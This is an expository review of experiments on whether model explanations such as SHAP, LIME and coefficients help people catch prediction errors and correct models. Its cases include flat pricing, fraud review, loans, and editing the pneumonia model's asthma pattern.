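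In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged answers from a language model, and those with no idea how to solve a problem did better with an explanation than with the answer alone. Some explanations gave arguments for and against the answer, and others set out or summarised the model's reasoning. Such text can contain facts and steps that a reader new to the subject can check with ordinary logic. A bar labelled "age: −3" has no steps to check, so the finding does not contradict the claim that people need prior knowledge to spot an error from feature importance.

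## Whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes

Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people use what they already know about flats, incomes or loans to catch a model's errors. Researchers worry most about overreliance, which means following a model's prediction when it is wrong.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of overreliance. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and is right 80% of the time, and people follow it 70% of the time, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. They will be correct in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. If an explanation raises the rate at which they follow it to 90% in both situations, their accuracy rises to 74%, but the share of the model's errors they catch falls from 30% to 10%.

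### A one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of flats. Everyone saw the same eight attributes of each flat, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Most workers had a model's help, and they all saw practically the same predictions, but the description of the model varied. Some learned that it used all eight attributes, and others that it used only two. In each group, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions.

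With two attributes, the formula on the screen was

$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

This explanation was exact, whereas LIME approximates a model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for. They then worked through twelve more. For each one, the people who had a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

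The last flat tested whether people would catch a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula gives $1,516,000. The formula would give $816,000 for the same flat with one bathroom, and few buyers would pay $700,000 more for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat.

People who saw the two-attribute formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight attributes, although everyone would have done better by copying their model's price. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country.

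The researchers invented this flat, so it has no true price, but people without a model valued it lower. They also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, but the first experiment's results for it are hard to reconcile. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price (p = 0.38), yet the estimates of people who saw coefficients were much further from the actual price (p < 0.001). If an estimate lies between the two prices, moving it away from one moves it the same distance towards the other, so the two tests should roughly agree. Because they don't, the flat with three bathrooms is better evidence.

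### Overloaded or persuaded?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers overwhelmed people, who then failed to notice how odd the flat was. In their third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all twelve flats before hearing about any model, and then revised their estimates. The coefficients did no harm this time, perhaps because people had already looked at the flat and had their own estimate to return to.

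In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some saw a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. Among those who didn't see the message, people shown the model's coefficients again stayed closer to its price than people who weren't, both for the flat with three bathrooms and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Among those who saw the message, this difference disappeared for the first flat and was no longer significant for the second.

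This fits the overload account, but two coefficients and a constant are not much information. People may instead have noticed the bathrooms and believed the formula. Someone who accepts that each bathroom adds $350,000 will find $1.5 million sensible. The red message would help these people too, because it suggests that the formula doesn't apply here. Asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the flat had would help distinguish the two accounts.

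A pilot for the third experiment supports the second account. In the pilot, people estimated each flat's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-attribute formula with earlier flats made estimates closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen (p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had absorbed the formula's price per bathroom and per square foot. If so, the coefficients had changed how people valued a flat, much as SHAP values changed where the estate agents set their sliders, and had weakened the independent judgement people needed to catch the model's error.

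The researchers themselves did find the model's flaw by looking at its coefficients. They designed the strange flats after seeing that the model added $350,000 to its predicted price for every extra bathroom. But unlike the participants, who were trying to price flats, the researchers were looking for a weakness.

### What random bars can achieve

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), 796 online workers compared bar charts for two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. Each worker did this ten times. The researchers had trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, then tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

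One group saw placebo explanations, in which the importance scores were random numbers. The others saw SHAP values or the coefficients of two kinds of linear model, ridge and lasso regression, which differ in how they keep coefficients small. The "dense" data had 19 numeric attributes, and the "sparse" data added eight more, mostly categories. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
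|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Random bars contain no information about the models, so one would expect 50% in the first row. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people without a useful explanation chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown. The screen displayed this error, although the instructions told participants not to rely on it. Choosing this way gives the right answer in five of the ten dense comparisons and six of the ten sparse ones, which almost exactly matches the placebo group's results.

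SHAP's 69.5% is nearly 20 points better than guessing, but judging by the placebo group, the content of the SHAP values probably accounts for only about 9 of those points. On the dense data, it probably accounts for about 3. The ridge and lasso groups both did worse on the sparse data than the group shown random bars. This result is harder to interpret because their bars were the models' own coefficients, so they were also judging different models from the SHAP group.

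SHAP's advantage over the placebo may also overstate its benefit over no explanation, because the placebo's random bars might distract people or point them to the wrong attributes. A group that saw the listing and the errors without any bars would show whether the random bars did this.

### Sorting true alarms from false ones

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) studied how people judge single predictions, rather than how they pick the better of two models. People who check a model's alerts for fraud or disease judge single predictions every day. In the first experiment, 102 students judged ten people whom a random forest had predicted, sometimes wrongly, to earn more than $50,000 a year. For each person, the students saw five attributes and the model's confidence score, gave an answer, and then saw the same person again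 with SHAP values.

The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them. This difference is not significant, and a further test showed that any true difference was probably smaller than 5 percentage points. They might have found more errors if they had seen the SHAP values first, since people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

Afterwards the students discussed the cases in groups and wrote 22 reports. They took sensible-looking SHAP values as evidence that the prediction was right, and typically adjusted the confidence score mentally when a value looked odd. One group noted that the probability was fairly low mainly because the person had made a capital gain, which seemed like it should have raised the probability instead. Adjusting the score this way is a sound use of SHAP values, because the students were estimating what the prediction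 would be if the model had treated the attribute properly.

However, the method can only find errors caused by the model treating an attribute badly. A 48-year-old with a master's degree and a managerial job might earn only $40,000 because the company is failing. The model would predict a high income for good reasons, and every SHAP value would look right. Errors like this come from facts missing from the table, and a good model may make few other errors. Someone who treats sensible reasons as proof that a prediction is correct will accept all of these errors.

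In the second experiment, 57 participants, mostly graduate students in computing, judged whether pupils had passed mathematics. Some saw SHAP values and others did not. The results are too imprecise to say much, because they are consistent with SHAP values doing anything from halving the odds of a right answer to multiplying them by 2.6. Weerts and colleagues had expected SHAP values to help more when the values matched human intuition, which the team had measured beforehand with 20 other students, but they found no sign of this.

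Weerts and colleagues also compared the reasons people wrote down. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. They found similar gaps for four other pupils and conclude that large SHAP values draw attention to attributes people would otherwise ignore. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, because the researchers searched all the words in the replies for the largest differences. One of the five attributes, paid maths classes, had a SHAP value of only −0.01, when the largest values were typically about 0.1. Still, their conclusion is plausible, and it means SHAP values can change which attributes people consider without making them better at finding errors.

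### The same fraud analysts, two conclusions

Perhaps students lack the knowledge to use the scores well. Two studies tested professional fraud analysts, and their results conflict. Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, reported that explanations significantly increased analysts' accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study in 2024 with the same three analysts and online merchant but new transactions, and found no benefit.

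The merchant's model gives each transaction a risk score. It approves low scores and declines high ones automatically, and the analysts review most of the cases in between. In both studies they worked with the transaction data alone, with the score added, or with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for models built from decision trees. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the following:

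| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud in the sample | 50% | 15%, as in reality |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random attributes; irrelevant attributes |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

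$$\text{Regret}=\frac{0.8\times(\text{value of good orders declined})+3\times(\text{value of fraud approved})}{4\times(\text{value of all good orders})}$$

The 4 in the denominator represents the sale itself plus three times its value in future business. If the analyst declines a good order, the customer has a 50% chance of taking this sale elsewhere and a 10% chance of never returning, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. Approving fraud costs three times the order's value, through lost goods, penalties and further fraud. The formula in the paper gives this cost the wrong sign, which would turn missed fraud into a gain. With the sign corrected, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, and declining a good one costs $80.

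These are the main results, in percent except for the time:

| | Regret | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good orders declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 18.7 |
| Score | 8.9 | 51 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 12.0 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7 | 67 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 10.6 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 66 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 12.1 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 58 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 8.0 |
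| Score and random attributes | 9.0 | 56 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 10.0 |
| Score and irrelevant attributes | 9.7 | 62 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.5 |

The effect of showing analysts only the model's score depends on the measure. Their accuracy rose by almost 6 points, but only because they declined fewer good orders. They caught no more fraud, and missing fraud is the expensive error, so regret hardly changed.

Adding explanations to the score made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or the share of cases that analysts passed on. Real explanations also did no better than random attributes, or than irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. But analysts were surer of their decisions with real explanations than with the score alone, and they rated the quality of information very low when the attributes were random or irrelevant. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study of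 fraud analysts also found that explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy.

The new measure alone can't explain why the two studies disagree. In a sample that is half fraud, accuracy is the average of the share of fraud caught and the share of good orders approved. With the 2024 figures, accuracy would be about 69% for the score alone and 64 or 65% for the three real explanations. If the analysts had behaved in 2021 as they did in 2024, the 2021 design would have made explanations look worse than the score alone rather than better.

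Either the analysts behaved differently or one of the results is due to chance. People search harder for fraud when half the cases are fraudulent, and an explanation may help more with that kind of search. Being able to pass on a difficult case could also matter, as could the analysts' earlier experience with the explanations. Chance is also a real possibility because, with 200 and 300 transactions and an accuracy of around 75%, two conditions have to differ by about 8 points to reach significance, so a significant result will often exaggerate the true effect. Amarasinghe and colleagues made their changes all at once, which made their study more realistic but makes it impossible to tell which one made the difference.

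The 2024 study has its own weaknesses. The analysts always saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, and the placebos last. Their approval rate rose as they went, from 72% of cases to about 86%. Fatigue or habit could therefore explain why the share of fraud they caught fell from 49% to around 39% with real explanations. The drop could also be chance, since each condition contained only about 75 cases of fraud.

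Explanations may have slowed analysts down less than the average times suggest. The averages appear to include a 600-second penalty for each case an analyst passed on. Analysts passed on 3.2% of cases with SHAP and 2.2% with the score alone, which would account for 6 of the 16 extra seconds. SHAP was also the first explanation they saw, and they may have needed time to get used to it.

### When the model is right and when it is wrong

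Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications with eleven attributes. One group worked without the model, and another saw its prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: SHAP values, a rule, three similar applicants or three counterfactuals. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone decided on eight more without feedback, and the model was wrong on three of those.

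SHAP values did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The estimated effect was positive (p = 0.035), but Cau and Spano had set a significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses.

Their results for the individual loans are more revealing. Averaged over the five groups that had the model's help, these are the percentages of people who agreed with it:

| Model's prediction | High confidence | Low confidence |
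|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 57 |
| Wrong | 79 | 72 |

Overall, people agreed with 70% of the model's correct predictions and 77% of its wrong ones. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, while someone who always copied the model would have scored 62.5%. People responded to the model's confidence but could barely tell its errors from its correct answers.

A model tends to be wrong about people whose records are misleading, such as an applicant with a good credit history who defaults anyway, and a person working alone would make many of the same mistakes. Some of the agreement with wrong predictions would therefore have occurred even if the model had not misled anyone. The figures leave out the group that worked alone, so they do not show how much. The result for wrong predictions with low confidence also comes from a single loan.

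Counterfactuals may have done better. Cau and Spano say these explanations improved accuracy overall but may sometimes have confused people when the model was right. Their coefficients suggest instead that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. However, the comparison seems to be with the group that worked alone, and it would be strange if people who saw a wrong prediction did better than people who saw none. Cau and Spano also ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so a new experiment would need to confirm it.

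A second paper, Cau and Spano's *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), has the best evidence on how SHAP values affect decisions when the model is right or wrong. It combined the loan data with data from a similar experiment on job applicants, and compared people who saw attributions for the individual case with people who saw rules or a summary of how the model behaves. When the model was right, attributions increased the share of correct decisions. Based on the paper's coefficients, the share rose from 49% to 59% when the model's confidence was low and from 73% to 81% when it was high.

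But anyone who agrees with a right prediction is correct, so this result could mean that attributions make people more discerning or just that they make people agree more. Only decisions on wrong predictions can show which, and the analysis has just 133 of those, all on cases where the model's confidence was low. Cau and Spano divided the participants by need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Attributions seemed to reduce copying among those low in the trait and increase it among those high in it (p = 0.041 for the difference between the two effects).

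The size of this effect is unclear because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, copying fell from 28% to 11% in people with a low need for cognition and rose from 17% to 24% in people with a high need for cognition. The coefficients in the table imply a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%, at least for the job applicants. The second set is more believable, since 72% of people in the loan experiment agreed with the one wrong prediction made with low confidence. Either way, a p-value of 0.041 from 133 decisions is weak evidence that people with a high need for cognition are easier to mislead. The analysis also had no group without explanations and left out the model's high-confidence errors, which are the most dangerous.

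### Bias that works through another attribute

Some mistakes are systematic errors about a group of people. If a loan model subtracts points for being female, an attribution chart can show this, and the explanations in *Preference for Explainable AI* revealed such penalties. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention this use as a reason to want transparent models, even though theirs did not help people catch errors. For example, a court may need assurance that a model does not rely on race or on proxies for race.

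A proxy, an attribute that correlates with a protected one and can stand in for it, is much harder to spot. Suppose a loan model has no column for ethnicity but subtracts 10 points from anyone living in a certain district. Half of the minority applicants live there, compared with a tenth of the others, so the model subtracts an average of 5 points from minority applicants and 1 point from the rest. On the chart, everyone in the district has the same bar for "district", whatever their ethnicity, and it looks like an ordinary judgement about location.

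A reader can see the problem only if she knows who lives in the district. To decide whether the penalty is justified, she also needs to know whether people there repay less often than otherwise similar people elsewhere. The attribution contains neither fact. A designer could print the correlation next to the bar, which would at least show her where to look. An explanation can also omit an attribute that the model uses, so a chart without "ethnicity" does not prove that the model ignores ethnicity.

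### Explanations that are themselves wrong

Even when a model's prediction is correct, an explanation can misdescribe the model. The placebo conditions are an extreme case. Fraud analysts who saw irrelevant attributes complained about the quality of the information but lost the merchant about as much money as before. They had the full transaction record and years of practice, so they could ignore the explanation. Baer and colleagues' participants had only a heatmap to guide them, and they did much worse when it was badly misplaced.

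A plausible error is probably more dangerous than an absurd one. No analyst will believe that the last digits of an IP address reveal fraud, but an estate agent has little reason to doubt an explanation in which a district with many Green voters adds 650 euros per square metre. The model might really add only 150. If wrong scores shift people's estimates as much as the scores in Bauer and colleagues' experiment did, about a quarter of the way towards the score shown, the agent's estimate of the district's effect ends up 125 euros higher than it would with a correct score. Checking the model's predictions against real prices would not reveal the error, because the predictions are right, and their accuracy would give her more reason to trust the explanation.

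## Whether people can correct how a model uses its attributes

Someone who catches a mistake in a prediction can overrule it, but the model stays the same and will probably repeat the mistake in similar cases. If she changes the model instead, her correction applies to every later case, and so does any error in it. For example, a counsellor who wrongly lowers one graduate's risk rating has misjudged one person, but removing college education from the model would change the predictions for every graduate who registers.

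### What a clinician sees in the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model learned simple rules, including the rule from the earlier example that asthma lowers the risk of death. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), it learned this rule because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care.

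The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew how to correct what the networks had learned about asthma, but decided not to use the networks on patients because nobody could see what else the models had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a generalized additive model, which gives each attribute its own curve and adds up the values. Theirs also includes terms for ten pairs of attributes:

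$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β0 is a constant, f_j is the curve for attribute j, and f_ij is the term for a pair. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest on this data. A clinician sees one graph per attribute, and the graphs describe the model exactly. A higher line means a higher risk. The line for age, for example, rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. On the asthma graph, the line is lower for patients with asthma than for those without it.

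To repair the model, an editor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose that everything else about a patient adds up to −2.0 and that asthma contributes −0.5 (these figures are invented):

| Asthma term | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.5 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Removed, 0 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Redrawn, +0.5 | −1.5 | 18.2% |

If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 10%, it sends this patient home under the original model but admits him after either edit. The other curves don't change, so the editor can work on one attribute at a time, although she also has to check any pair of attributes that includes asthma.

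### Right for the records, wrong for the hospital

The asthma pattern accurately describes what happened to these patients. Caruana (2022), in the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they go straight to intensive care, and that 25% would die if the hospital sent them home. An insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care needs the 5% figure, while a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the 25% figure.

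More testing on similar records would not reveal the problem. If nearly all asthmatic patients in the records received intensive care, 5% is the right answer for the test data too, and a model edited to predict 25% will score worse on that data. The correct value therefore has to come from medical knowledge or a study of what happens without the treatment.

Caruana also advises keeping a suspect attribute in the table while the model is trained, and editing its curve afterwards. He doesn't explain why in the slides, but the earlier example of living area and heated area suggests that without the asthma column, the model could learn part of the same pattern from a related column such as wheezing, where an editor would be less likely to notice it.

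The graphs also showed the researchers patterns they had not been looking for. According to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody in the 1990s had noticed that a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, because the rule-based system had not produced rules about them. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with chest pain also got earlier and more aggressive care, but would change that term only if further investigation confirmed it. This caution is sensible, since a surprising curve can be correct. We can't tell from the researchers' own accounts how often other clinicians would spot such a pattern or "repair" a curve that was right.

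### Redrawing the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves with a mouse. Users can delete an attribute's effect, drag part of a curve up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or force it to only rise or only fall. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of people the edit affects. It also logs the edits so users can undo any of them.

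The team and a physician used it to remove the asthma effect from a model of the same pneumonia data. The model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, so they raised it to the risk of slightly younger patients. This lowered the accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. But the edit affected only 28 of them, so it made the prediction wrong for 7% of that group. An editor who checks only the overall accuracy could seriously harm a small group without noticing.

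People sometimes edit a model for reasons other than their beliefs about an attribute. In a model of sepsis in children, the physician raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings, although many of these were probably measurement errors, because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang, Kale and colleagues say they would make different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

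The other users studied were seven data scientists who already worked with additive models. In sessions of about an hour, they used the tool to edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. They rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 on average for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment. This is good evidence that such people like the tool, but the study did not test whether their edits improved the model.

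The participants also disagreed about what to change. The model gave people with almost no debt a slightly lower chance of repaying than people with a little debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because someone without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway. One expected other attributes, such as the number of open accounts, to account for inexperience, and the other didn't want the model to penalize people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable changing the curve without asking a finance expert. So people can agree on what a pattern means and still disagree about whether the model should use it. Wang, Kale and colleagues warn that their safeguards can't stop someone from adding a harmful bias, whether by accident or on purpose.

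### Healthcare workers who edited the training data

Most models have no curves to redraw, but people can change a model's data and retrain it. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 70 people from a Slovenian university's network who had experience caring for diabetes patients. Of these, 63 were under 30. The model was a random forest that predicted diabetes from eight attributes, using the records of 768 Pima women. Its initial accuracy was 80%.

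Participants could drop an attribute, set upper and lower limits to exclude patients with extreme values, or let the software correct problems such as outliers. They had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. One group saw a summary of the data and its flaws, another saw SHAP importance scores and decision rules, and a third saw everything.

Of the people who saw everything, 88.8% raised the model's accuracy, and their final models were significantly more accurate than those of either other group. The other two groups did not differ significantly from each other. Bhattacharya and colleagues report some improvement by 59.25% of those who saw the data summary and 40% of those who saw importance scores. These percentages match 16 of 27 people and 10 of 25, but the paper lists the group sizes as 25 and 27, so either the percentages or the group sizes are swapped.

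The groups did not differ significantly in a test of how well they understood the system, or in how well they thought they understood it. All the groups had explanations, so the study can't show whether people with importance scores edit better than people without them.

The accuracy gains are also hard to interpret. Participants saw the new accuracy after every change and were told to return to their best version. If someone makes five useless edits, each as likely to raise the figure as to lower it, there is a 97% chance that at least one will raise it. Some of the improvement would therefore probably disappear with new patients. But chance can't easily explain why the third group did better, since 75% of its manual edits succeeded, compared with 46% in the group that saw importance scores.

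Asking experts to maximise accuracy is also a poor test of whether they can correct a model, because a nurse who followed that instruction with the pneumonia model would have left the asthma pattern unchanged.

In interviews with 30 more healthcare workers, 16 indicated that importance scores and rules were not enough to act on. They tended to judge the attributes by their own knowledge. One said that glucose matters most for diabetes and that nurses, unlike some specialists, don't consider insulin important. The same person thought medical students could use the system to learn how each factor affects the predictions. The system could therefore change the beliefs that people are supposed to contribute to it, and a student might apply those lessons to patients very different from the Pima women in the data. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and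 AI* (2024) mentions a third study whose results were still under review, which brings the total to 174 healthcare experts.

### Rewriting the model's rules

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let people edit the explanation itself, which was a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as whether someone is over 40. Users could add, delete or change questions, and the software converted the edited tree into a neural network that followed the new rules. In a version called CoExplain, they could also ask the system to suggest new thresholds or a rearranged tree, which they could accept or reject.

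The participants were 43 people from a university in Singapore. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it alone, and 14 used CoExplain. They worked with models of income, house prices and heart disease, each with four or five attributes. To test understanding, the researchers used forward simulation, first with the tree hidden and then with it on screen. These are the percentages of the model's predictions that participants guessed correctly:

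| | Income: hidden | Shown | Houses: hidden | Shown | Heart disease: hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 66.6 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Edited alone | 80.6 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| CoExplain | 81.4 | 91.9 | 80.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 93.9 |

The two editing groups did much better than the first group, but they were also predicting different models. Predicting what a model will do is much easier for someone who wrote its rules. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Chen, Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to active learning, in which people remember better what they produce themselves. To test this, they could have given each edited tree to a second person who only read it.

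For accuracy, the researchers split each dataset into two parts with different patterns. They trained the original model on one part and derived a "guideline" rule from the other, which they gave to participants as background knowledge. These are the average accuracies of the final models:

| | On the original model's data | On the guideline data |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edited alone | 59.8% | 71.4% |
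| CoExplain | 69.9% | 75.7% |

People who edited alone therefore made the model 19 points worse on the data it was trained on and 22 points better on the data behind the guideline. The improvement varied a lot between tasks, and the overall difference between the three groups on the guideline data was not significant. Whether the edits count as a correction depends on which data better resemble the cases the model will be used on.

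The experiment shows that people can add knowledge to a model when someone has just given them that knowledge. A doctor, however, has to decide for herself whether her own rule or the model's is right. In an earlier study of 14 people using the same kind of editor, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. That preference would have been useful in the asthma case, but it would do harm whenever the model had found a real pattern that people didn't know about.

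CoExplain also changed some people's minds. One participant, who had wondered why the system gave age so little priority, concluded, "now I see age isn't a strong factor." Another noticed that it kept rejecting age and decided to "just follow the AI and see." Participants accepted about 90% of the suggested changes. Chen, Bai and colleagues count such shifts as part of aligning people and AI with each other, but they did not measure what participants believed about the attributes before and after using CoExplain.

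### When the disagreement shrinks

If an explanation changes an expert's belief before she edits the model, she may correct too little. Suppose that she correctly believes a certain attribute lowers the price of a flat by 200 euros, while the model adds 600. They disagree by 800 euros. With the averaging rule from the estate agents' experiment and a pull of 0.25 towards the explanation, her new belief is

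$$0.75\times(-200)+0.25\times 600=0$$

Her disagreement with the model has fallen to 600 euros, although the model is still wrong by 800. If a company investigates only disagreements above 700 euros, it will miss this one. If she edits the model to match her new belief, she will delete the attribute's effect when she should have reversed it.

Her edit would still greatly improve the model, reducing its error from 800 euros to 200. She might also resist the explanation more, as confident estate agents did when an explanation contradicted them. With their pull of about 0.15, her estimate would move to −80 euros, and the visible disagreement would be 680. Repeated exposure could make things worse. With a pull of 0.25 in every session, a disagreement of 800 euros would fall to 600, then 450, then about 338, although no experiment has tested whether the pull stays the same across sessions.

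A simple precaution is to record what the expert believes before she sees the model's scores, and to compare the scores with that record. The company would still have her original −200, so someone could investigate the full disagreement with the model's +600. The record wouldn't prove that she was right, and if +600 were correct, her shift towards it would be an improvement.

### Filtering out what people consider irrelevant

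Designers can also hide a disagreement by choosing which attributes to show. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask people which parts of a few examples they consider relevant, use a second model to predict what they would consider relevant in new cases, and give those parts priority in the explanation. They tested this on text rather than tables, in two experiments with 118 and 161 participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative with the help of a model that highlighted words to explain its predictions. The researchers filtered the explanations using participants' own input in the first experiment and input from a panel of similar people in the second.

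The researchers found evidence that filtering improved decisions and reduced overreliance. It also made people feel they understood the model better. Some benefits may have come from the chance to give input.

A filter can help people overrule single predictions while hiding the disagreements they would need to see to correct the model. Suppose a model calls a review positive because "Friday" counts +3 and "disappointing" counts −2. The filter removes "Friday" from the explanation because people don't consider it relevant. The reader then sees a positive prediction next to a word that counts against it, so she overrules the prediction. But she can't tell that the model relies on "Friday", which she would need to know to repair it.

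In a table, the effect of showing only the attributes people consider relevant would depend on the kind of error. Clinicians consider asthma relevant to pneumonia, so the filter would keep it, and they could see that the model counts it in the wrong direction. But the filter would hide an attribute that should play no part, such as the month in which someone took out a loan. Lai and colleagues recognise that human explanations rarely aim to expose the explainer's flaws, and that imitating them may conflict with the goal of exposing a model's flaws. They also suggest abnormality as a different basis for selection. A version that showed people what they would not expect might better suit someone trying to correct the model.

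Unlike a relevance filter, the program in *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays contradictions on purpose. It shows a random forest's rules beside scores from LIME and two versions of SHAP, so that experts can check any conflict against what they know. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explainable AI had trouble relating the rules to the scores. Some flaws cause no disagreement between explanations, however. For example, all the methods could show that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death.

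### A trial with developers

Developers have the most freedom to change how a model uses its attributes. Kevin Bauer, first author of the investment and estate agent experiments, and colleagues registered a trial on this in March 2025, called *No, this is not how it's supposed to be*. They suspect that developers who see explanations may reject an accurate model because it doesn't match their expectations. The registry entry lists no results.

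The plan is for up to 200 professional developers to build a model of apartment prices from 5,090 listings in Germany's seven largest cities. They have ten days and work in one of four groups of 50:

| | Real attribute names | Masked names |
|---|---|---|
| With a SHAP tool | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Without it | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Developers who see masked feature names can't tell which column is the balcony, so they have few expectations to impose on the model. If the SHAP tool lowers accuracy with real names but not with masked ones, that would suggest developers used it to force the model to fit their beliefs. The best-performing developer in each group gets a prize, so participants have a reason to put accuracy first.

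Developers rank the attributes by importance before and after the task. At the start they also say whether each one raises or lowers the price, and roughly by how much. The researchers will therefore record beliefs before anyone sees a SHAP value, which was not done in the studies of healthcare workers and rule editors. Working with the data for several days will change some rankings even without the tool, and the researchers can use the groups without it to subtract that change. Developers who see masked attribute names presumably have to guess in the first ranking, so the comparison between groups 1 and 3 is the most informative about beliefs.

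The trial measures performance on listings that the developers haven't seen, which is a fair test for a model that predicts asking prices in the same market. It would be the wrong test for the pneumonia model, because a doctor who corrected the asthma pattern would have lowered the model's test accuracy and probably lost a contest like this one.
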